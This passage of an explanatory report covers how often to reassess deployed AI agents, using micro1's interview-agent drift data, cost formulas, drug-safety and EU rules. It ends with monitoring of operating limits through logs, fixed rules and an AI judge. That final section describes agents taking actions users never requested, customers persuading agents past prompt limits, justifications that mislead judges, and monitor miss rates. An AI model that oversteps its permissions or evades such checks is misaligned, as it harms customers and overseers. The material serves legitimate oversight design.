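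On 12 April, two weeks after the first batch, micro1 released a large software update with a new voice model, a rewritten speech component and a heavily revised prompt. In the two batches after the release, the index was 0.20 standard deviations higher than in the two before it, but the critical-failure rate was also 4.7 percentage points higher. The update may have fixed old faults and introduced a new one, but with only four batches, Zhang and Esposito do not claim that it caused either change. For comparison, they looked at 23 April, when the voice model's vendor launched a new version that micro1 did not adopt. The index barely moved around that date.

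Reassessing after every large release would have caught the April change but missed the largest single jump in the index, 0.34 standard deviations between the batches of 21 May and 1 June. That jump came seven weeks after the last production release, and the researchers could not explain it from the change log. An unlogged change may have reached production, the vendor may have changed the model without renaming it, or the candidates may have been different.

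### Drift as a random walk

To estimate how quickly a score goes out of date, Zhang and Esposito model the agent's quality as a random walk. Each week it moves up or down by an unpredictable amount that averages zero and has variance q. If the weekly movements are independent, their variances add up, so after h weeks the accumulated variance is qh. The last assessment was not exact either, and its own error has variance P. The uncertainty about the agent's present quality, measured as a standard deviation, is then

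√(P + qh).

The firm knows when it releases new software and can assess the agent afterwards, so the movement that matters most here is the part its records do not explain. The researchers therefore let the index jump freely at the three production releases and estimated q from the remaining intervals. The typical weekly movement was 0.086 standard deviations, which makes q about 0.0074. Including the release intervals gave a typical weekly movement of 0.075, so leaving them out did not reduce the estimate.

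The published forecasts imply that P was about 0.003. Four weeks after the last batch, the uncertainty is √(0.003 + 4 × 0.0074), or about 0.18. It grows to 0.25 after eight weeks and 0.30 after twelve. It reaches 0.20 after about five weeks, which equals the change around the April release, the largest of the three. If micro1 had stopped scoring interviews and released nothing, after five weeks it could no longer have told whether a change of that size had occurred.

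The horizon depends heavily on the choice of threshold. Uncertainty of 0.20 means roughly a one-in-three chance that the agent's quality differs from the last estimate by more than 0.20. If the firm accepted only a one-in-twenty chance, the horizon would be about one week. If it accepted a one-in-three chance but cared only about changes of more than 0.40, it could wait about 21 weeks.

Scoring more interviews in each batch would hardly help with the index. Even if the last assessment had been perfect (P = 0), the horizon would have been only about half a week longer, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from later movement. Larger batches would help more with the critical failure rate, which each batch measures poorly because such failures are rare. The rate's forecast uncertainty is 1.9 percentage points after four weeks, whereas later movement alone would produce about 1.5. After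 twelve weeks it is 2.9 points, which is larger than the 2.5% rate.

### How much weight the five-week figure can bear

The estimate of the typical weekly movement, 0.086 standard deviations, comes from only 14 batches, and its 95% interval runs from 0.041 to 0.180. Across that interval, the horizon ranges from 1 to 21 weeks. A retailer would need several months of repeated batches to estimate its own figure even this precisely.

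The random walk also describes the index's movement poorly. When the researchers let the index jump freely in late May as well as at the releases, the estimated weekly drift in the other intervals fell to zero, although they could not rule out a value as high as 0.151. The index seems to have changed in a few steps, with quiet weeks in between. An assessment of such an agent stays accurate until the next step, which could come after three days or three months, and may then be badly out of date. The five-week figure averages over these short and long gaps. This favours monitoring live data for sudden changes as well as evaluating on a schedule.

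Critical failures drifted more gradually, but a recording fault may have distorted the evidence about them. In August, a developer found that when a candidate reconnected during an interview, the system could start a second recording that overwrote the first. A trainer who watched the damaged recording might report a failure that the candidate never experienced. The fault may have been present for much of the study, and nobody knows how many of the flagged failures it caused.

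The candidates changed too. Between March and May, the share of interviews for software roles rose from 17% to 27%, which overlapped with the rise in critical failures. From June, a smaller share of candidates came through referrals (79% of applicants to jobs posted in April, but 44% of applicants to jobs posted in August). The researchers could not adjust for either shift because the recordings contain no information about the job or the candidate. Whether the agent or its users changed may not matter for deciding when to reassess, but it matters a great deal for deciding what to repair.

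Support tickets provide a partial check from outside the scoring programme. From May to September, interview-related tickets fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about other technical issues, and by about 7% a month relative to the number of interviews. Both declines are consistent with the improvement in the adjusted scores. But the ticket records begin on 5 May, so they cannot confirm the rise in critical failures in April's batches.

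Zhang and Esposito also cannot say whether the scoring programme caused the improvement, because it covered every part of the deployment and left no comparison group. None of the logged code changes cites a finding from the trainers, and the changes did not cluster in the days after the trainers finished a batch.

The biggest limitation for the retailer is that the trainers' checks cover how smoothly an interview runs, not whether the agent stayed within its permissions or passed a case to a person when it should have. An agent's voice quality and its handling of disputed charges may drift at quite different speeds. The index could also miss serious deterioration in the interviews. On a channel for testing new versions before release, the trainers' overall impression fell from 8.5 to 3.9 out of 10 between spring and early summer, while the index barely moved.

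Esposito, one of the researchers, is micro1's chief economist, according to the Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government's *Professor Mark Esposito* page and the Tech Policy Press *Mark Esposito* page, so he may have an interest in showing that the agent improved and that evaluation is worth paying for. The paper does report the rise in critical failures, the recording fault and the lack of causal evidence, none of which makes the firm look good. Still, it is a preliminary working paper about one company's product, and the five-week figure needs to be replicated elsewhere before anyone adopts it as a rule.

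### Models that change under the same name

Independent researchers usually cannot score a company's live sessions, but they can ask a commercial model the same questions again later. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had models decide how much to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. Facchini sent identical prompts to GPT-4.1 in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, using a dated model name that is supposed to identify one fixed version.

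Over the year, the pattern of nine preferences changed by more than chance would explain, although no single change was statistically significant under the strictest test. For example, the advantage for founders from elite universities shrank from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations. Over the five weeks from September to October 2026, Facchini detected no change, and the advantage was 0.38. The model version was not saved with the 2025 responses, so the only evidence that they came from GPT-4.1 is the code that sent the requests.

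Facchini also repeated the five-week comparison on other models. The DeepSeek and Mistral models showed no change that survived correction for multiple tests. Claude Fable 5.1's preference for elite founders grew clearly, from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations. GPT-5.6 Sol's preference fell by half, but it had varied nearly as much within a single run in September, so Facchini attributes the fall to instability rather than drift. Google had meanwhile begun to answer requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash with its successor, Gemini 3.8 Flash. An owner who waited five weeks between assessments would have missed no detectable change in some of these models, but would have missed the replacement of Gemini 3.7 Flash.

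Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, found a much larger change in how GPT-5 responds to users who express delusions or conspiracy theories. They compared their results from early October 2025 with those of an existing benchmark from mid-August, using the same 14 opening prompts. In August, harmful behaviour such as reinforcing a delusion was about ten times as common as helpful behaviour such as pushing back, but by October the ratio had reversed. The model name they used, gpt-5-chat-latest, refers to whatever version is current, so a change is less surprising than it would be under a dated name. The retailer should therefore at least find out which kind of model name its agent uses.

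A dated model name does not guarantee constant behaviour. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports a change in a Claude model that its vendor documents as a fixed snapshot. In June the model reasoned before answering in 59% of trials, but when the researchers later restored the configuration, it reasoned first in every trial. One component of the measured bias halved while another stayed the same, so a single summary score could have hidden the change.

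Drift can also be greater on some questions than on others. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) tracked web-searching chatbots in the weeks before the November 2026 midterm elections. After 25 days, most models' answers about presidential actions had changed by less than the gap between different models' answers on the same day. But answers about a quarter of the actions had changed noticeably more than answers about the typical action. Similarly, an agent's average behaviour could hold steady while its handling of one kind of request changed.

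Facchini concludes that changes to the model, rather than fixed intervals, should prompt a new audit. That works when the provider announces the change, but GPT-4.1 gave different results after a year under an unchanged name. Facchini also wants providers to announce these changes and state the model version in every response. Until they do so reliably, periodic assessments remain useful for catching unannounced changes.

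### Other deployed agents

Changes to the software around the model can change an agent even when the model stays the same. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) held the model constant and tested 35 successive releases of the programming agent Qwen Code on the same 50 tasks. The share of tasks solved ranged from 23% to 39% and did not improve significantly over time, while later releases used nearly twice as much computation. Every change that the researchers linked to a drop in quality had passed the project's automated checks. These results come from benchmark tasks rather than live use. The five programming agents in the study averaged between 1.5 and 18 releases a week, compared with micro1's three production releases in five months. A five-week horizon that assumes no releases is of little use for an agent that its developers update every few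 days.

*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi et al., 2026) describes a customer-support agent that looks steadier. It answers questions about a referral programme at the company T-Tech. Over about five weeks, it closed between 84.4% and 87.8% of each day's conversations without a human operator, and average customer satisfaction stayed between 4.08 and 4.10. T-Tech trained and runs the model itself, so no outside vendor could replace it unannounced, which may explain some of the stability.

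However, critical errors are so rare that their rate could double without visibly changing either daily figure. In a randomised test of the same agent, experts found them in 0.7% of the conversation segments they reviewed. If the retailer's agent began to settle disputed charges alone, the share of conversations it closed without staff would rise, which might look like progress.

None of these studies fully separates a change in the agent from a change in its customers. *CARE* (2026) comes closer, with a support agent for a food-delivery platform in seven regions. The platform splits its live traffic between the new agent and the existing one. If satisfaction falls for both at once, the likely cause is the customers or the delivery service rather than the new agent. The retailer could similarly keep an unchanged copy of its agent on a small share of sessions, provided the vendor cannot alter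 the copy's underlying model.

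## How are the dates of early and later assessments set?

After about five weeks without new scores, the recruitment firm micro1 could no longer have ruled out a change in its agent as large as the one around its biggest release. The right date for the next assessment depends on both drift and how much money the firm loses when its agent gets worse, so it may be earlier or later than five weeks. The more a firm would lose, the sooner it should replace old results.

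### The cost of assessing and the cost of not knowing

Zhang and Esposito express this trade-off in a formula. Let c be the cost of one assessment and h the number of weeks between assessments, so that the retailer spends c/h a week on assessing its agent. The drift rate q is the variance of the agent's unexplained movement in one week. Drift adds no variance just after an assessment and has added qh just before the next, so on average it adds qh/2. The loss weight κ (kappa) converts variance into money. It is the amount the retailer loses per week for each unit of variance in its estimate of the agent's quality. If the assessments themselves are precise, the weekly cost that depends on the interval is

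c/h + κqh/2.

The first term falls as the interval grows and the second rises. The sum is lowest where c/h² = κq/2, which gives the best interval:

h* = √(2c/(κq)).

Suppose an assessment costs the retailer $2,000, the loss weight is $34,000, and the agent drifts as fast as micro1's quality index, for which q is 0.0074. Then the interval h* is √(4,000/251.6), or about four weeks. The drift rate comes from data, but both dollar figures are invented. $2,000 would pay people to score about 150 sessions at roughly $13 each.

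With a four-week interval, the retailer spends $500 a week on assessments and loses about $500 a week through drift it has not yet measured. An interval of two or eight weeks raises the total from about $1,000 to about $1,250 a week, so the retailer doesn't lose much if its interval is wrong by a factor of two.

The loss weight is the hardest of the three numbers to obtain. It depends on the number of sessions, the cost of a failed session, and how unevenly the failure rate responds to changes in quality. Suppose 6% of the retailer's 7,000 weekly sessions fail, at a cost of $100 each. If the agent were half a standard deviation worse, 11% would fail, and if it were half a standard deviation better, 3.4% would. A retailer that considers these two cases equally likely should expect 7.2% of sessions to fail. The 84 additional failures a week would cost $8,400. The variance is 0.5², or 0.25,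 so one unit of variance costs $33,600 a week, close to the loss weight above.

Zhang and Esposito also use $100 as an illustrative cost, in their case for handling one candidate's complaint, but they consider values from $25 to $250. The table shows how changing one or two inputs affects the four-week interval.

| Change from the example | Best interval in weeks |
|---|---|
| None | 4.0 |
| The drift rate q is four times as high | 2.0 |
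| The agent handles twice as many sessions | 2.8 |
| Sessions and the cost of each failure both double | 2.0 |
| An assessment costs $4,000 | 5.6 |
| A failure costs $25 | 8.0 |
| The drift rate falls to a quarter | 8.0 |

The interval between checks approaches zero as the cost of a check approaches zero. Code should therefore compare every refund with the $100 limit, while people should read conversations only every few weeks. Zhang and Esposito point out that "evaluate continuously" is the right advice only when checks cost nothing or drift is infinitely fast.

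### Where the formula can mislead

The formula assumes that the retailer can act on whatever an assessment finds. If nobody can change the agent, assessing it has no value, however often it is done, so a company cannot judge its evaluation budget separately from its repair budget. Zhang and Esposito give an example with two suspected faults. Exactly one is real and causes a loss of 10, and each repair costs 1. A team with time for one repair gains 4 on average by guessing and 9 by knowing which fault is real, so the information is worth 5. A team with time for both repairs gains 8 by making both, so the information is worth only 1.

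At micro1, scores arrived every two weeks, but the production agent changed only three times in five months. Fewer problems may therefore have been fixed than found, although the record would look the same if each release bundled many changes. The retailer can respond to some results without a software release. On the day it reads them, it can lower the refund limit or send all disputed charges to staff.

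The short formula also ignores the sampling error of each assessment. This hardly matters for the quality index, since with 150 sessions per batch and the spread between interviews that Zhang and Esposito measured, their full expression gives 3.9 weeks instead of 4.0. Sampling error matters much more for critical failures, which a single batch measures poorly, so a retailer worried about rare failures has to consider sample size as well as the date.

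The drift rate is also uncertain. Across the 95% interval for micro1's typical weekly movement, the best time between assessments in the example ranges from about two to eight weeks. This range is narrower than the 1 to 21 weeks for the five-week horizon because the formula takes a square root. But if quality stays constant between a few sudden jumps, the drift rate is zero and the formula gives no finite time between assessments.

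### Faults that start suddenly

The reasoning behind the formula comes from manufacturing, where inspectors use control charts to plot measurements from regular samples and look for values outside set limits. In a 1956 paper on the economic design of these charts, Acheson Duncan considered a process that runs well until a disturbance shifts it into a faulty state. Zhang and Esposito adapted his reasoning to a process that drifts gradually. Since micro1's quality index seems to have moved in a few steps, Duncan's assumption of sudden shifts may suit agents better.

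A simplified version of Duncan's problem does not require a quality index. Suppose the retailer's agent develops a new fault once every 20 weeks on average, and each fault costs $500 a week until an assessment finds it. Each week of average detection delay then adds $25 (500/20) to the expected weekly loss. If the next assessment always finds the fault, the average delay is half the interval between assessments. Running an assessment that costs c dollars every h weeks therefore has an expected weekly cost of c/h + 25h/2, including losses from faults. For a $2,000 assessment, this is lowest at an interval of about 12.6 weeks.

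An assessment may also miss the fault. If each one finds it with probability d, the fault survives an average of (1 − d)/d further intervals of length h, and the average detection delay becomes h(1/d − 1/2). If an agent mishandles a dispute in one session in 1,000, a random sample of 150 sessions has only a 14% chance of including such a session. With that chance of detection, the best interval is 3.5 weeks, and the fault still runs for about 23 weeks on average before anybody finds it.

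If the retailer instead spends the same $2,000 on finding and reading disputed charges, the chance of detection rises to 95% and the best interval is 12 weeks. The average fault then runs for less than seven weeks, and the combined cost of assessments and losses falls from about $1,150 a week to about $330. In this example, choosing which sessions to read lowers the combined cost far more than choosing the best date does.

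Manufacturing researchers also set the date together with other parts of the sampling plan. *An Algorithm for the Determination of the Economic Design of X-Charts* (Goel, Jain and Wu, 1968) solves Duncan's model for the sample size, control limit and sampling interval together. Later papers let the interval vary. In *An economic evaluation of variable sampling interval Shewhart control charts for means* (1987), the wait before the next sample depends on the latest result. *Determining the most appropriate sampling interval for a Shewhart X-chart* (1986) proposes switching to another convenient interval when disturbances become more or less frequent.

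The retailer could follow either idea, for example by holding the next assessment two weeks after a worrying result and six weeks after a clean one. *Economic Design of a Partially Dynamic Control Chart* (1989) notes that constant intervals are not necessarily optimal, but that companies tend to prefer fixed designs because they are easier to administer. Many assessments of AI agents probably stay on a fixed calendar for the same reason, since reviewers need to know when they will be working.

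### The first assessment

The formula applies once regular assessments are under way. The date of a new agent's first assessment depends first on how long the agent takes to handle enough sessions. By the rule of three, the retailer needs 3,000 sessions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a behaviour that occurs in one session in 1,000. Its agent handles that many in three days, while an agent with 50 sessions a day would take two months. For a behaviour that occurs in one session in 20,000, the retailer would have to wait 60 days and the other agent's owner more than three years.

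These waiting times assume that the retailer checks every session, which is too expensive when a person has to read them. If people read only the disputed charges, which arrive at a rate of about 20 a day, the retailer needs three days to collect the 60 disputes required to look for a failure that affects one dispute in 20. If the failure affects one dispute in 200, the retailer needs 600 disputes, which takes 30 days.

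The retailer should start reading sessions before the 30 days are up. A mishandled dispute on the third day is evidence of a fault however few sessions the retailer has read, and it can repair or withdraw the agent at once. It needs the larger number of sessions only to trust a clean result. Assessments can therefore justify restricting an agent well before they can justify giving it more freedom. The retailer might read the first 60 disputes after three days, look again after two weeks, and decide about a $200 refund limit only after a month.

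Faster drift in new agents would be a second reason to assess often at the start, but the memory experiments give conflicting results on whether this happens. The micro1 data cannot resolve the question. The firm's records of job postings and their AI interviews go back to September 2024, so the agent was probably not new when scoring began in March 2026. Shorter intervals in the first weeks are a sensible precaution, but no field measurement shows how much shorter they should be.

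### After a change

A new model, tool, permission or group of users puts the retailer partly back where it was in the first week. Suppose it expects a new model to raise or lower the agent's quality by about 0.20 standard deviations, as much as quality changed around micro1's April release. The variance of such a jump is 0.04, the same as that of 5.4 weeks of ordinary drift. After the switch, even results from the day before are as uncertain as results more than five weeks old would normally be, which is beyond the four-week interval in the example.

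The count of clean sessions also starts again. If the old model handled 3,000 sessions without mishandling a dispute, that is weak evidence of how often the new model will mishandle one. The retailer should therefore return to its early schedule, first assessing the new model after a few days and giving it no additional freedom until enough sessions have accumulated.

Some old evidence may remain valid. If the retailer gives its agent a tool for issuing store credit but doesn't change the payment software, the retailer still has good reason to believe that the software blocks cash refunds above $100. But it has no evidence about how the agent uses store credit, and some of its evidence about disputed charges may no longer hold, because the agent can now placate a customer with credit when it should pass the case on.

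A full restart after every change would also be impossible for many agents. Developers update some programming agents every few days, so the owners would never get past the start of the early schedule. A practical rule has to separate changes that restart the schedule from those that need only a quick set of tests. A new underlying model or permission to spend more money should clearly restart it, while a corrected spelling mistake in the prompt should not. Most changes lie in between, and the owner has to judge them individually.

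### Whether later intervals should grow

According to the formula, the retailer should lengthen the interval only if drift slows, unreliability becomes less costly, or assessments become more expensive. Drift may slow once engineers have fixed the obvious faults, the retailer has stopped adding tools, and the vendor keeps serving the same version of the model. Unreliability may become less costly because monitoring catches more faults. If monitoring quickly finds three out of four new faults, only a quarter are left for the assessments to find, and the best interval in the example with sudden faults doubles from 12.6 weeks to about 25.

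Good results show that the agent was reliable on the dates it was assessed, but the time between assessments depends on how much its quality changes from one date to the next. After three assessments, the retailer has observed only two changes. Even if each assessment measured quality perfectly, a 95% interval for the typical change would run from about half the estimate to more than six times it. The retailer would need many more assessments before it could reasonably claim that its agent hardly drifts.

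Meanwhile, the stakes often rise. At micro1, the number of interviews nearly doubled between March and September 2026. All else being equal, doubling the volume doubles the loss weight and shortens the best interval between assessments by about 30%. Users may also grant an agent more freedom over time, as Claude Code's users did. The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) reports that releases of agents accelerated sharply in 2025 while their levels of autonomy rose. A retailer can check its own agent's permissions and traffic, since industry trends cannot show whether that particular agent has gained autonomy.

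A good assessment can lead to higher stakes. Suppose the retailer is pleased with the results, sends its agent twice as many sessions, and raises the refund limit so that each failure costs twice as much. The loss weight is now four times as high, and the best interval falls from four weeks to two. If the good results also lead the retailer to assess only every eight weeks, it will pay about $4,300 a week in assessments and losses, compared with about $2,000 at the two-week interval. The retailer can respond to good results by giving the agent more freedom or by assessing it less often, but doing both at once is expensive unless the agent's drift has slowed a great deal.

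Some harms also take months to develop. Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, argue that tests before release cannot detect harms such as users becoming emotionally dependent on an AI companion or losing skills they have handed over to an AI system. Customers who ask about a parcel are unlikely to become dependent on the retailer's agent, but the retailer's staff could lose practice in settling disputes. Later assessments of such effects would have to follow the same people over time, because a random sample of recent sessions would not reveal the change.

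### The lengthening schedule for medicines

European drug-safety law uses intervals that grow with time. *Directive 2001/83/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001), as it stood at the end of 2020, requires companies to send regulators periodic safety update reports on their medicines. By default, they report at least every six months during the first two years on the market, once a year for the next two years, and every three years after that. Each report contains a scientific evaluation of the medicine's risks and benefits, its sales volume, and an estimate of how many people have taken it.

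These intervals apply to medicines authorised before 21 July 2012 whose authorisations do not set a reporting frequency. For newer medicines, the authorisation specifies how often the company must report. Regulators can demand a report at any time and can change the frequency for public health reasons. The law exempts most generic medicines from routine reports unless the regulator has concerns or has made reporting a condition of the authorisation.

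The last interval is six times as long as the first. If every report cost the same, the formula would justify this only if the drift rate multiplied by the loss weight had fallen to one thirty-sixth of its initial value. Article 107c, which sets the intervals, contains no such calculation. A large fall is conceivable for a medicine, because the substance stays the same and doctors gradually discover its rarer side effects as more people take it. An AI agent, however, may change within six months, because developers often replace the underlying models.

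The procedure is also slow by software standards. For medicines sold in several EU countries, regulators have 60 days to assess a report, the company and the member states have 30 days to comment, and the assessors then have 15 days to revise their assessment. That makes 105 days, three times the five-week horizon at micro1, before the responsible committee takes up the matter at its next meeting.

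Williams and Scurrell nevertheless consider drug surveillance the closest precedent for monitoring slow harms from AI, because it can reveal effects in groups that the trials before approval did not cover. The retailer could copy the requirement to state exposure by reporting how many disputed charges the agent handled and how many of those it mishandled. A company that copied only the intervals would be using a schedule justified mainly by the product staying the same, even though its agent changes.

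Drug regulators can also set one schedule for all medicines with the same active substance, counted from the date of the first authorisation. The equivalent for AI would be one schedule for each underlying model. That would cover behaviour common to every product built on the model. But two retailers can give the same model different tools and refund limits, so each would still have to assess its own agent.

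### What European AI rules require of model developers

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains such rules for models. Its safety and security chapter applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning models whose capabilities could cause large-scale harm. The chapter does not regulate individual AI systems. Providers can sign the Code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), they may also show compliance in other ways, and the European Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026.

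A signatory must run quick evaluations, which may be automated, at "trigger points" throughout a model's life. It can define these points by time, computing power used in training or operation, stage of development, number of users with access, or what the model can do in its surroundings, for example through new tools. It must describe and justify its choice in a written safety framework. If the quick evaluations, monitoring after release or reports of serious incidents raise concern, the signatory must broaden the assessment or carry out a full one.

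The provider must carry out a full assessment at least before the model goes on the market, and again whenever certain conditions for updating its report on the model are met. In that report, the provider must explain why it considers the risks acceptable and name the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. When it repeats an assessment, it need not redo the parts that are still appropriate.

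The Code also requires the provider to review its safety framework every 12 months after placing a model on the market. The provider must check whether its procedures are still adequate for current and expected uses, and whether it has followed them. It must do so earlier if it has good reason to think the framework has become inadequate, for example after a serious incident or near miss involving its own model or a similar one. Even if a model changed substantially several times within a year, the annual review would only examine whether the procedures had dealt with those changes properly, and would not test the model itself.

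METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has written a sample framework for such developers that specifies what triggers quick and full evaluations during development and deployment (METR, 2025). A retailer could similarly run its fifty test disputes after every change to the prompt, and carry out a full assessment when it changes the model, adds a tool or raises the refund limit. The Code also lists gradually expanding access, based on monitoring after release, as a possible safety measure. For the retailer, this would mean increasing the agent's share of customers or its spending limit in steps, with enough sessions between steps to detect the failures that matter.

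Article 72 of the AI Act, which applies to AI systems rather than models, requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them throughout their lifetime but sets no interval for full assessments. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the EU has postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Many agents will not be subject to these obligations even then. An agent that refunds purchases, for example, is probably not high-risk, because a system counts as high-risk only if it is a regulated product, is a safety component of one, or is used in one of eight listed areas, such as the administration of justice or access to education.

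Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that the Act assumes an AI system's risks remain relatively stable after deployment, which is doubtful for an agent that adapts and acts on its own. They consider the regulators' tools for intermittent oversight inadequate for the same reason. The legal schedules therefore leave a large gap. A retailer whose agent is not high-risk gets no assessment date from these rules, and the developer of the agent's underlying model has obligations that concern large-scale risks, not whether a customer's disputed charge reached a member of staff.

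### Ninety days and other round numbers

A company that has measured neither drift nor losses may choose a review every 90 days or every quarter, which is easy to remember and fits its other reporting. This can be reasonable, but the best interval depends on how much a fault costs. In the example with sudden faults, the best interval was about 12.6 weeks, or 88 days, provided that each assessment reliably found the fault. It was close to 90 days only by coincidence, because the costs were invented. If the fault cost $5,000 a week instead of $500, the best interval would be four weeks.

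In the drift example, a 90-day interval is too long. It would cost the retailer about $1,770 a week in assessments and losses, roughly 77% more than the four-week interval. For 90 days to be optimal, either the loss weight would have to be about $3,300 instead of $34,000, or the agent's typical weekly movement would have to be about 0.027 standard deviations, which is less than a third of Zhang and Esposito's estimate and below the lower end of their 95% interval.

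Zhang and Esposito conclude from their data on critical failures that a quarter without evaluation would have left micro1 unable to tell whether its failure rate was at the top or the bottom of the range it had experienced. This is more direct evidence against relying on quarterly reviews alone at micro1, but it comes from one agent, and some of that agent's critical failures may have been recording faults.

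Shorter round-number intervals, such as micro1's fortnightly batches or the weekly transcript reading that Anthropic recommends, are no better supported. A retailer has to start with some convention, but it can choose one that produces the data it lacks. Scoring a batch of disputed charges every two weeks for the first six months would give it about 13 batches, nearly as many as Zhang and Esposito used. It can then estimate how much its agent's scores on disputes vary between batches, and use its refund ledger and complaint records to make a first estimate of what a failure costs.

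## How is adherence to operating limits monitored between full assessments?

If the retailer scores a batch of sessions every two weeks, its agent handles 14,000 sessions between batches. To learn whether the agent kept to its operating limits in those sessions, the retailer first has to make each limit measurable.

### From a written limit to a measurable rule

Software can check every refund request against a limit such as "Refund at most $100", but the retailer must first decide what the amount includes. If a customer returns a $95 coat and the agent also refunds $12 for delivery, the total is $107, yet software that checks only the price of the goods will approve it. The retailer must also decide whether the limit applies to each refund, each order or each customer. "All refunds on one order, including delivery, may total at most $100" is precise enough that two programmers would find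 the same number of violations in the same records.

Checking a limit such as "Do not act beyond the customer's request" takes judgment. Suppose a customer writes that a lamp arrived broken, and the agent cancels two other items in the same order. The agent used a permitted tool correctly, so the violation is visible only in the conversation, where the customer never asked for the cancellation.

The retailer can still make this limit more precise by writing down what counts as a request, as Anthropic did for Claude Code's automated check on actions. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, whatever the agent chooses on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. The question "can we fix this?" is not an instruction, and a request to clean up branches (parallel versions of the code) doesn't authorise deleting a whole batch of them. The retailer could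 decide that a complaint about one item authorises action on that item only. However, a programmer can authorise almost anything in her own project, whereas a customer cannot authorise a $300 refund by asking for it. The retailer's rule must therefore require both that the customer asked for the action and that the retailer permits it.

### The action log and fixed rules

Every later check depends on a record of what the agent did. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety and security research, recommends logging at least an anonymous session identifier; the versions of the model, prompt, tools and rules; each tool call with its inputs, permission check and result; and any approval or intervention by a person. People should be able to verify compliance from this log without relying on the agent's explanation. The retailer should therefore take refund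 amounts from the payment software rather than the agent's summary.

The software that records a refund request can also block it. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) proposes that every tool call, request for credentials and outgoing message should pass through an independent enforcement point that the agent cannot disable or alter. A limit in the payment software meets this standard if the agent has no access to the settings, but an instruction in the prompt doesn't, because the agent may misread it or a customer may talk the agent out of it. As the risk becomes more severe, the response can increase from extra logging to pausing the session and consulting a person, and then to blocking the action or isolating the agent.

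*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) describes a monitor that withholds an agent's answer when simple fixed rules suggest a mistake. The monitor took a median of 7 microseconds per session, compared with 3.6 seconds for the language model's work. The rules varied in accuracy. When one group of rules withheld an answer, the answer was wrong 85% of the time, against 56% of answers overall. When another group did, the answer was wrong only 24% of the time, so withholding answers at random would have worked better. That group looked for suspicious numbers and did badly partly because it mistook list numbering and dates for them. Before the retailer trusts a rule, somebody should read the first few dozen cases it flags.

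### An AI model as judge

The retailer can have a second AI model read each session to check the limits that code cannot. Qi and colleagues advise using fixed checks for hard rules and using AI judges only to give graded risk scores and choose which cases people should read. One reason is that a fluent justification can convince an AI judge that an unsafe action was safe.

Anthropic's judge therefore reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, not the agent's explanations. When Anthropic added the agent's messages and the tools' results, the judge performed worse on a test set of overeager actions, which went further than the user wanted. When Anthropic gave it only the tool calls, the judge missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

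The judge works in two stages. A fast filter, instructed to block when in doubt, first checks each action, and the model reasons at length only about the actions the filter flags. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, adding the second stage cut the share of harmless actions wrongly blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. But on 52 real overeager actions, it raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to.

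The 17% is uncertain. It corresponds to about nine of 52 actions, and even if these were a random sample, the 95% interval would be roughly 9% to 30%. But Anthropic collected them from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so the set excludes overeager actions that nobody noticed. The judge may miss those more often.

Error rates also depend on what the judge has to find. In a later study, Anthropic reports that the judge missed 11% of clearly dangerous commands. On synthetic attacks by the safety organisation Apollo Research, it missed 12% before Anthropic improved it and 7% afterwards. The retailer can't infer from these figures how often a judge would miss an unrequested cancellation.

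### How a human sample corrects the judge

Suppose the retailer's judge has the same error rates per session as Anthropic's has per action, so that it catches 83% of sessions in which the agent went beyond the customer's request and wrongly flags 0.4% of the others. If the agent goes too far in 1% of a week's 7,000 sessions, the judge flags 58 of the 70 violations and 28 harmless sessions, 86 in all. If the true rate is 0.1%, the judge flags 6 of the 7 violations and again 28 harmless sessions. A 90% drop in violations therefore reduces flags by only 60%, and five out of six of the remaining flags are false.

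The retailer can correct for this. Let p be the true share of violations, s the share of violations that the judge catches, and f the share of harmless sessions that it wrongly flags. The share of all sessions that it flags is then

a = sp + f(1 − p),

which gives

p = (a − f)/(s − f).

With a = 0.48%, s = 83% and f = 0.4%, the true share is about 0.1%. But when violations are rare, a small error in f can change this estimate a lot. If f were actually 0.48%, the same flags would imply no violations. It is then safer for people to read every flagged session, which here means only 34 a week.

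Reading the flagged sessions reveals false alarms, but people can find the violations the judge missed only by reading sessions it cleared. A simple random sample of those sessions finds very few. If 1% of all sessions contain a violation, the judge misses 12 violations a week among about 6,900 cleared sessions. A reader who samples 100 cleared sessions each week will find one about every six weeks.

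A two-stage judge makes missed violations easier to find by sampling. In this example, the fast filter flags about 650 sessions and the second stage clears about 570 of them. Those 570 contain about 7 of the 12 missed violations, so a random sample of 100 would include more than one on average. The retailer should also read some of the sessions that the filter cleared, because they contain the other 5. It then estimates the misses in each group separately and adds the estimates. Pooling the two samples would overestimate the misses, because the retailer deliberately read a larger share of the doubtful sessions.

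The calculation assumes that the human reader is correct, which may be too generous. *AgentLens* (2026), a paper on reviews of programming agents, describes human scoring of long sessions as exhausting and error-prone. In informal experiments, an AI judge agreed with the human scorers at least as well as they agreed with one another. This agreement doesn't prove the judge was right, because an AI judge and a tired reader can overlook the same things.

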